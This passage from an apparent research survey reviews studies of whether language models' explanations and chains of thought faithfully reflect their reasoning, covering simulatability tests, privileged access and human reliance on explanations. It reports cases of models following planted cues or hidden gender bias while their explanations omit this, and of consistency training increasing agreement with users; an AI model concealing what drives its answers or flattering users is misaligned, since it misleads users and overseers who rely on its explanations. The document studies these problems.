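Their own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require editing the model's reasoning. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation by hiding random sets of words and recording how the output probabilities change. It then compares the two lists of contributions, much as Wiegreffe and colleagues did with T5. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means the answer and the explanation depend on the same words. Parcalabescu and Frank consider CC-SHAP closer to the model's workings,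 but still call it a measure of self-consistency.

### Training a model towards one test

If the tests measured the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using their method FaithMATE. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, and one test scores them. The researchers then train the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. They ran the experiment on OpenBookQA and LogiQA with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

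For a model trained towards test i, the gain on test j is:

gain = score on test j after training − score on test j before training

Training towards one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Both counts exceed the 36 expected if improvements and declines were equally likely, but the effect is far from reliable. Training towards the unlearning score improved the other scores, including CC-SHAP, more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases. Training towards the four text tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. The gains were small, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training.

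Two of the tests seem to conflict. When the researchers trained models to respond to mistakes inserted in the explanation, the paraphrasing score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. A likely reason is that a model scores well on the mistake test by changing its answer when the explanation changes, but scores well on the paraphrasing test by keeping its answer. A model that becomes more sensitive to its explanation may also react to harmless rewording.

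Combining models made this conflict clearer. Sun and colleagues added together the weight changes from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on early answering and the other on filler. The combined model scored 0.376 on early answering, compared with 0.121 for the original model and 0.167 for the better of the two trained versions. But the paraphrasing score, which should be 0, moved further from it, from −0.022 to −0.040.

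Some of the improvement came from reasoning that supported the answer better. Before training, one model was asked for a good way to improve health and chose a spa trip, but wrote that a spa's main benefit "might not directly equate to general health improvement". After training, it made the same choice and wrote that rest promotes health. The new explanation fits better, but it may be no closer to how the model chose that answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent record of a model's reasoning to check these scores against.

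## Predicting a model from its explanations

Anyone who can use a model can record its answers to other questions, even without a record of its reasoning. An explanation that describes what the model relies on should help an observer predict those answers. Researchers call this property simulatability. To test it, they show an observer a question, the model's answer and a related question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the related question, first without the explanation and then with it. The observer is usually another language model but can be a person. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's actual answer, even if that answer is wrong.

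Suppose a model answers "Portrait Records" and explains that it first identified the album containing "Barracuda", Little Queen, and then the company that released the album. A researcher then edits the passages so that the song is on a different album, released by Capitol Records. An observer who trusts the explanation will predict "Capitol Records". If the model uses the album to find the company, the prediction will be right. If it links the song directly to Portrait Records, it will probably repeat its first answer, and the explanation will have misled the observer.

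Some related questions are poor tests. Both kinds of model would give the same answer to "Which company released Little Queen?", so their answers wouldn't distinguish them. A question can also be too distant from the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, explaining that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to know what weight it would assign to the bill, which the explanation doesn't cover.

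Observers can often guess the second answer without any help, so researchers subtract that accuracy:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

An observer who is already right 90 percent of the time can't improve by more than 10 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest possible improvement:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

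In their experiment, observers predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.50 percent of the time without explanations and 82.05 percent with them, a gain of 9.55 percentage points. Observers without explanations were wrong 27.50 percent of the time, so the normalised gain is 9.55 / 27.50, or about 0.35. The explanations therefore reduced errors by a net 35 percent or so. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

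The measure uses behaviour as a stand-in for reasoning, as does the first of the three assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg identified. A model that had learned an accurate summary of its habits could score well even if its explanations didn't describe how it computed any particular answer.

### Evidence lists and self-explanations compared

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used this test to compare lists of evidence with models' own explanations. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages can't answer. They paired questions about the same passage, making 1,204 pairs, and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini was the observer.

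The researchers found the evidence by changing parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the answer, much as ContextCite does. They put the highest-ranked sentence into a fixed template that begins "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In other versions, they gave only the most important word or had GPT-4o mini turn the selected evidence into a fluent explanation. For self-explanations, the models either answered first and then explained, or reasoned before answering.

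The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Evidence rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

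Reasoning the model wrote before answering was the most useful, followed by a quoted sentence, then an explanation written after answering. The choice of sentence also mattered. For Llama, the highest-ranked sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, but a random one raised it by only 4.5.

These gains may have little to do with how the models reach their answers. In the prompts that Hong and Roth print, GPT-5 mini gets the two questions and the first answer but not the passage, so an explanation can help just by revealing some of the passage. This could be why a full quotation helped so much more than a shorter rewrite of the same evidence.

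In one example, the model's reasoning more or less gave away its answer to the second question, which asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. The reasoning stated that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with that information GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

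Hong and Roth also gave the observer one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. The gains were nearly as large:

| Model to predict | With Llama's reasoning | With Mistral's reasoning | With Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each model's own reasoning worked best for predicting that model, but another model's reasoning produced about 90 percent of the gain on average. On a measure that gives partial credit, Mistral's reasoning was slightly better than Qwen's own for predicting Qwen. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

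The results for evidence lists also depended on the observer. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini, the gain from Llama's most important sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from its reasoning fell only to 17.9.

In another experiment, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, with or without their explanations, and gave it the passage during the test. Learning from the quoted sentences changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Learning from Llama's reasoning raised it by 15.3 points, so that reasoning did more than reveal the passage. But it may have improved the small model's general reading comprehension, which would also bring its answers closer to Llama's.

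The question pairs are a further limitation, because two questions about the same passage may have nothing else in common. A perfectly faithful account of how a model found Barracuda's record company might not help anyone predict its answer about the length of the band's tour. Hong and Roth also report gains without the underlying accuracies, so readers can't calculate normalised gains to compare with other work.

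### Eighteen models and real records

Mayne and colleagues chose related questions that differ in only one or two details. They drew the questions from seven collections of records on subjects such as heart disease, income and whether employees leave their jobs. For example, one record describes a male patient in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure, and the model has to predict whether he has heart disease. The related question uses another record from the same collection, and the two patients might differ only in age and blood pressure. Using real records avoids the unnatural combinations that can result when a program edits a question.

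The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs. Five models served as observers, four of which were also among the 18. Every model's explanations helped on average:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
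| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The first and third rows show the lowest and highest scores in the study. Scores rose steadily with size within the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. The test doesn't rely on a planted cue changing a model's answer, so it still works on models that ignore cues.

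The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 percent on diabetes records but only 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. On those dilemmas, one Gemma model's explanations scored −30.4 percent, so observers would have done better without them.

Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes in a model's answers. When a model gave the same answer twice, Qwen3-32B as an observer wrongly predicted a change 38.8 percent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 percent with it. Stronger observers made this mistake less often and gained less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 points, while the three smaller observers improved by 11 or 12.

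Mayne and colleagues also gave observers the raw chains of thought of the Qwen 3 models, which helped less than the explanations in the models' replies. This seems to contradict Hong and Roth's findings, but their models wrote about 30 to 35 words of reasoning in a field meant for it. The Qwen 3 chains averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, and observers may have had trouble finding the relevant parts.

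### Explanations that misled every observer

In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved and killed the men again. Its explanation had not mentioned gender, and an observer who believed that explanation would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would go straight again.

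The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers make a wrong prediction after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model. The name is a little too strong, because an explanation can meet the definition even if all five observers would have been wrong without it. Some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake.

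Most of the misleading explanations did not fit the pattern of hidden social bias that the GPT-5.2 example suggests. In the income records, changing a person's education or occupation raised the rate of misleading explanations, but changing their race, sex or age did not. In the breast cancer records, the rate was 1.83 times as high when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had difficulty explaining how they used relevant information.

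Randomness is another possible cause of wrong predictions, because a model can change its answer and its explanation when asked the same question again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness overlook this. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect by asking two models each question repeatedly. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for the largest Gemma model. The actual gain was about 35 percent for both. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from 100 percent and about a seventh of Gemma's.

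### Do models have privileged access?

An explanation might help an observer predict a model's answers even if it contains nothing specific to that model. For example, any sensible account of why a patient probably has heart disease could improve the observer's guesses. To claim that a model's introspective explanations offer more than this, one has to show that the model has information about itself that an outsider lacks.

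*Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2024) defines a model as having privileged access if it explains itself better than another model can, when both have equal resources and the other model can also see the first one's inputs and outputs. The other model needs to see these because the first could learn about itself just by observing its own answers, which an outsider could do equally well.

In an influential 2024 paper, *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues asked a model to predict its own output for a given input. It did so more accurately than another model could, but they found no such advantage in predicting whether a hint would change its answer.

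Mayne and colleagues looked for privileged access by swapping explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and measured the normalised gain again. These are the averages for the three best models in each family:

| Family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
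| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanations than from another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The related question described someone with more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models disagreed about it. All five observers predicted a model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

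The advantage is real but small, since explanations from other families provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain, close to the share that Hong and Roth found for borrowed reasoning. Some of the remainder may come from chains of thought, since a model can consult its own when it explains an answer. That can't be the whole reason, because the Gemma 3 models don't write chains of thought and still had a small advantage.

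In 2026, other researchers tested for privileged access in a different way and found none. They collected unexpected responses from Qwen3-8B to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused each response. They used the same results to train both Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a particular edit would change Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when the researchers swapped the two models' roles.

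The two experiments gave the outsider very different tasks:

| | Mayne and colleagues | The test with Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider knew about the other model | Nothing | Many examples of its behaviour |
| What the outsider produced | An explanation of its own, identical answer | A yes-or-no prediction about the other model |
| Advantage of the model itself | 1.7 to 4.3 points | None |

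In the swapping experiment, the outsider had explained its own answer, not the other model's, and the researchers reused the text. The result shows that models have different habits and that their explanations partly reflect them. It doesn't rule out that an outsider could have learned those habits from examples, so it doesn't meet Li's definition. The paper's conclusion that explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs is therefore too strong. In a summary of their work, Mayne and colleagues offer a simpler possibility, that models learned some facts about themselves during training.

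The two findings are compatible. A person who sees one answer from a model, without a large record of its past behaviour, learns more from the model's own explanation than from another model's. But a company with such a record may be able to train an outside model to do just as well.

The evidence is mixed. Li reports that in earlier experiments with colleagues, models explained some of their own computations better than other models could, especially when there was little training data. That would fit the idea that a model needs examples to explain another model as well as that model explains itself. But one of those experiments used hints and the same pair of models, Qwen and Llama, and found that models had an advantage in explaining themselves. Nobody has explained why the results differ.

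### Rewarding reasoning that makes a model predictable

If a good explanation makes a model's answers easier to predict, researchers can use successful predictions as a reward in training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with questions that contain a cue, such as the user's opinion about the answer:

1. The model reasons and answers with the cue present, then answers the same question without it.
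2. An observer model reads the first response and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence directly. It makes up to ten attempts, until the observer predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely, and the reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

The reward doesn't discourage the model from following the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model answered "no" and argued that the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that it would normally say "yes" because the husband had asked to keep the doughnut, but that it would adjust its response to the user's opinion. It then answered "no" again, so it still followed the cue, but a reader could now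 see this from the explanation.

To score the explanations, Hase and Potts combine the share of influenced answers that the observer detects (D) with the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue (F):

score = √( D × (1 − F) )

A model that attributed every answer to the cue would score zero, because F would be 1. This guards against the problem in Mehta's experiment, where models told to report hints often appeared to report hints that weren't there.

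Training raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four collections of questions. On one of them, the observer detected 87 percent of influenced answers, up from 12 percent, with a false alarm rate below 3 percent. The improvement carried over to cues and collections that the model hadn't seen in training. Instructions worked less well. With the best prompt, which described the test in detail, a large Qwen model scored 25 points lower than it did after training. Training usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

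The method helped little with cues against an answer, such as a fake comment in the prompt that marks one option as incorrect. The Qwen model's score rose from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect this is because language models have difficulty with negation.

The training also didn't help much with ordinary changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different mixture. Separate training on such changes improved the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four collections, an observer who saw only the answers also improved, so even this gain didn't come from the reasoning. The model's answers had apparently become more consistent. Training on cues didn't help with ordinary changes, and training on ordinary changes didn't help with cues. A model that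 has learned to report that it deferred to a professor may therefore be no more reliable about whether it used Little Queen.

### Explanations that keep up with the model

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour. If researchers record how a model reacts to hints and train it to describe those reactions, the descriptions may be out of date by the end of training. Li lists this as one of the main obstacles to this kind of training, because new descriptions are expensive to collect.

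Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the descriptions can stay accurate without new data. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if someone removed a hint from the question, and trained it on the correct replies for the original model. A second part of the training kept its answers close to the original ones:

total error = explanation error + λ × change in the model's answers

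The number λ sets the strength of the second part. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, so the original description was no longer true in some cases. In those cases, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 percent of the time, although it had learned only from descriptions of its old behaviour. The figure was 82 percent in a test of whether the model judges people more kindly when they tell their own story, and 63 percent in a test of whether its refusals depend on who asks.

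When λ was zero, the effect reversed, and the explanations matched the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues also varied how often the training descriptions agreed with the model's current behaviour. The explanations matched the current model when at least about 70 percent of the descriptions agreed, and became poor when 60 percent or fewer did. Qwen learned to describe itself even from descriptions of Llama's behaviour, though accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent.

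The explanations also reflected behaviour that the model learned from other data. The researchers trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented subjects, but not to explain its answers. It then correctly described the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5 percent of the time, while a model without this training could only guess.

Guo and colleagues also copied hidden states from one question to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ at zero. This suggests that the trained model uses much of the same computation to answer and to explain. The researchers consider their results evidence of a form of privileged access, because the training never described the model's new behaviour.

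But the explanations cover only what the model would answer without the hint. The prompt contains the whole question, so the model could work out its answer again while ignoring the hint. It could then describe the hint's effect correctly without being able to explain how it reached either answer. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model has full access to its own computations. They trained and tested each model on a single type of cue, and leave open whether broader training would work as well.

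The test with Qwen and Llama did use broader data, and the training worked better for predictions than for explanations. The models became better at predicting the effect of removing a hint, although the training data hadn't targeted hints. When asked an open question about why they had given an answer, only the larger of the two models improved noticeably at identifying the hint's influence.

### Matching the description and the behaviour

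When a model's explanation doesn't match its behaviour, training can change either one. Suppose the explanation is that the model found Portrait Records through the album Little Queen, but the model gives the same answer when the passages place the song on another album. Researchers could train the model to give the explanation that it remembered the company, or train it to find the company through the album named in the passages.

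Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat both as cases of self-consistency and argue that developers should train for it directly. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can't penalise a contradiction between two responses. They propose adding a term that scores related responses together:

objective = usual objective + λ × average consistency of related responses

For a chain of thought, one would change the parts of the question that are decisive according to the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Pres and colleagues expect the two directions to help each other, because a model that behaves consistently is easier to describe.

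Parcalabescu and Frank's warning about self-consistency applies here too. A model could learn to change its answer whenever its stated reasons imply a different one, while its hidden states produce the answer in some other way. Agreement between reasons and answers may still be enough for a user who only needs to predict the model's behavior, provided it extends beyond the kinds of questions used in training.

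Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also become consistent in useless ways, for example by giving responses so cautious that nothing contradicts them. They want developers to also reward helpfulness, or to limit how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. They cite experiments in which training for consistency made models more likely to agree with users. Their paper makes an argument but reports no new experiments, and they leave open how much accuracy a more consistent model would lose.

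## What explanations do for the people who read them

Someone who asks a model which company released "Barracuda" usually wants to know whether its answer, "Portrait Records", is right, not how the model found it. A justification explanation can help even if the model never used the evidence in it, because checking two sentences from reliable sources takes less time than searching for the answer.

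Readers may not check the explanation. A model can argue just as fluently for Capitol Records, the wrong answer, and a reader who takes the argument for the model's actual reasons may trust that answer more than they would have without an explanation.

### The verification argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose a program claims that there is a way through a maze. Finding a route could take a long time, but if the program draws one, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. A bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists, though. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, not just to one of them.

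Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a reader verify the answer. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to show that the review is favourable, because the rest of it may be scathing.

Fok and Weld looked through 29 results from earlier studies for cases where a person and a program together did better than either alone. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, including two on trivia and Wikipedia questions, the team did better. In 21 of the other 24 it did not. In the remaining three it did, but the program's advice and confidence score were enough without an explanation. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known.

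Some researchers conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A person may guess the answer to a puzzle and work out a proof afterwards. Others can check the proof even though it doesn't describe how the person found the answer. By contrast, the weights of a large linear model describe its reasoning exactly but don't help someone check a prediction.

### Stock predictions and hidden photographs

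Biran and McKeown tested justifications on stock predictions, which are a hard test because nobody can verify a prediction about next week's share prices. They used a classifier that predicts whether a stock will rise or fall over ten business days, and showed its predictions to 33 crowdworkers, who made 1,948 decisions to buy or avoid a stock. Some predictions came with no justification, and others came with a chart of the main features, a short text, or both.

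Workers who saw both made the right choice 32.17 percent of the time, compared with 23.85 percent for those who saw no justification. They also followed the classifier slightly less often, which Biran and McKeown take as a sign that the justifications helped people notice its mistakes. Average satisfaction rose from 2.54 to 3.38 out of 5.

Workers would have been more accurate if they had tossed a coin. The reported scores imply that about 79 percent of the stocks rose, but workers bought only about 22 percent of the time without a justification and 31 percent with both kinds. Because most stocks rose, buying more often would improve accuracy even if the choices were random, and the increase in buying could account for more than half of the gain in accuracy. The share of stocks they bought that rose did increase, from 57 to 68 percent, but random purchases would have reached about 79 percent.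 The experiment is therefore weak evidence that justifications help people recognise wrong predictions.

In their work on justifying verbs for images, Yang, Gao and colleagues tested whether people could identify the answer from the evidence alone. A model named the action in each of 170 photographs and picked five facts as evidence. The 24 participants saw only the facts and chose from six options. The table shows how often the person and the model both named the right action.

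| Evidence chosen by | Dissimilar options | Similar options |
|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 66.5% | 57.6% |
| The researchers' model | 77.6% | 71.8% |
| The same model, trained on human choices | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| People | 88.8% | 84.1% |

The attention model correctly answered "brush" for a photograph of a baby brushing its teeth, but its explanation listed the baby's mouth, hand, eyeballs, fingers and nose. People who read that explanation guessed that the answer was "skin". The other models' explanations mentioned the toothbrush.

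The score also counts some useful evidence as a failure. The attention model answered "eat" for a photograph of bread in a bakery, but its evidence included bread on a rack and on a pan. From that evidence, people correctly guessed "bake". A reader who had seen both the answer and the evidence could have caught the mistake.

### Showing answers to sub-questions

Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, looked for a way to warn readers about wrong multi-hop answers. They asked a T5 model a HotpotQA question, then asked it two simpler sub-questions separately. For example, one question is who the mother is of the Texas businessman who co-founded the company Ignite! Learning. Its sub-questions are who the businessman is (Neil Bush) and who his mother is (Barbara Bush).

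Fifty people judged whether the model had answered correctly. The 100 questions included 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones.

| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 58.17% |
| Question, answer and sub-questions | 56.57% |
| Question, answer, sub-questions and sub-answers | 63.50% |
| Question, sub-questions and sub-answers | 53.07% |
| Question, sub-questions, sub-answers and paragraphs | 57.00% |

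The sub-questions alone didn't help, so the benefit came from the model's answers to them. Across a larger set of questions, the model answered 85 percent of sub-questions correctly when its main answer was right and 64 percent when its main answer was wrong. A wrong sub-answer is therefore a useful warning that the main answer may be wrong, even though the model produced the two separately and the sub-answer doesn't show how it reached the main one.

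The improvement was modest, and people still accepted a little over half of the wrong answers. No group saw both the main answer and the paragraphs, so the experiment doesn't show whether sub-answers would help someone who can check the text.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model, Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so the explanations for wrong answers were justifications written on request and didn't describe how a model had reached those answers.

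The table shows how often participants gave the right answer. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

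Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Critics fear this over-reliance, but the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones. If these rates held for a more accurate model, adding explanations to sources would improve overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 57 percent of the time, although people who received wrong answers would still be less likely to notice the errors.

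Sources helped in both cases, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't click. Careful people may click more, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Checking everything isn't realistic, since almost 90 percent of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking, according to an estimate cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026).

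An explanation can also expose a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People answered correctly 30.3 percent of the time after a contradictory explanation and 16.7 percent after a consistent one. But the questions with contradictory explanations may have been easier.

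Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses showed at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, in some cases because it wrote out steps. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

### Studies from 2026

Two 2026 studies suggest that over-reliance depends on whether readers can see the evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Each person could consult the full article, three retrieved passages or an explanation by a language model.

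| Help with checking | Time per answer | Correct judgements | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the difference in missed errors was large. Judging by the averages, people accepted about 60 percent of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation, 26 percent when they saw the article and 19 percent when they saw the passages. The instructions probably made the explanations more persuasive. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer.

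In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 participants access to evidence in a fact-checking task. Some also saw an explanation of the model's verdict or of its uncertainty. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They used wrong verdicts 35.5 percent of the time without an explanation, 39.5 percent with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1 percent with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not significant.

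Unlike most of Theta's users, 64 percent of these participants opened both documents for every claim. The documents opened in the same window, which made checking easy. Explanations still seemed to reduce checking. People without explanations opened all the evidence 83 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 57 percent for people with them.

In Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, participants had no evidence to check. Groups of 25 judged answers by DeepSeek-R1 to university entrance exam problems that were too hard for them. Half of the answers were wrong. The reported scores give these acceptance rates:

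| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against improve their judgement. Their results don't support this. People who saw the full chain of thought judged as accurately as those who saw arguments for and against. They accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but hardly more wrong ones. The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3 percent, among people who saw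 only the answer. It was lowest, at 40.9 percent, among those who saw arguments for and against, but the groups were small.

More accurate models don't necessarily make their mistakes easier to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the justification. They gave equal weight to four groups of answers, so that a judge who accepts everything can't score well:

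score = ¼ × (sum of the judge's accuracy on each group)

The groups depend on whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without the justification. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because judges missed more of their wrong answers. Most judges were language models. In a small test with 19 students, justifications slightly lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, from 83.6 to 80.9 percent.

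For factual questions, rewriting the justifications in a clearer style didn't reliably help readers, but marking the claims that a separate fact-checking model had flagged did. This supports Fok and Weld's argument. Readers can look for contradictions in a justification, but they need outside information to check whether its claims are true.

Experience with a model doesn't solve the problem unless users find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong, 21 percent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent,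 so the arguments alone did not teach people which assistant to trust.

### When a faithful account is needed

A reader can check a single answer by looking at evidence that settles the question and comes from a reliable source, even if the model didn't use that evidence.

GPT-3.5's explanations for choosing between two nursing candidates never mentioned gender, although gender strongly affected the choice. An employer could confirm every stated fact about a candidate and still not discover this bias. Finding it requires either a faithful explanation or a comparison of the model's answers when only the candidates' genders change.

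Predicting failures also requires knowing what the model relies on. Suppose a model answers "Portrait Records" because that is the only company named in the passages. The two supporting sentences prove the answer correct, but a reader can't tell from them that the model may fail when the passages name a second company. A developer who knew about the shortcut could predict this failure and test for it.

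Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model, audit it or judge whether its reasoning will work on new cases. They describe a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. The diagnosis may be correct, but if the highlight shows what the program used, it is a reason to distrust the program on other patients.
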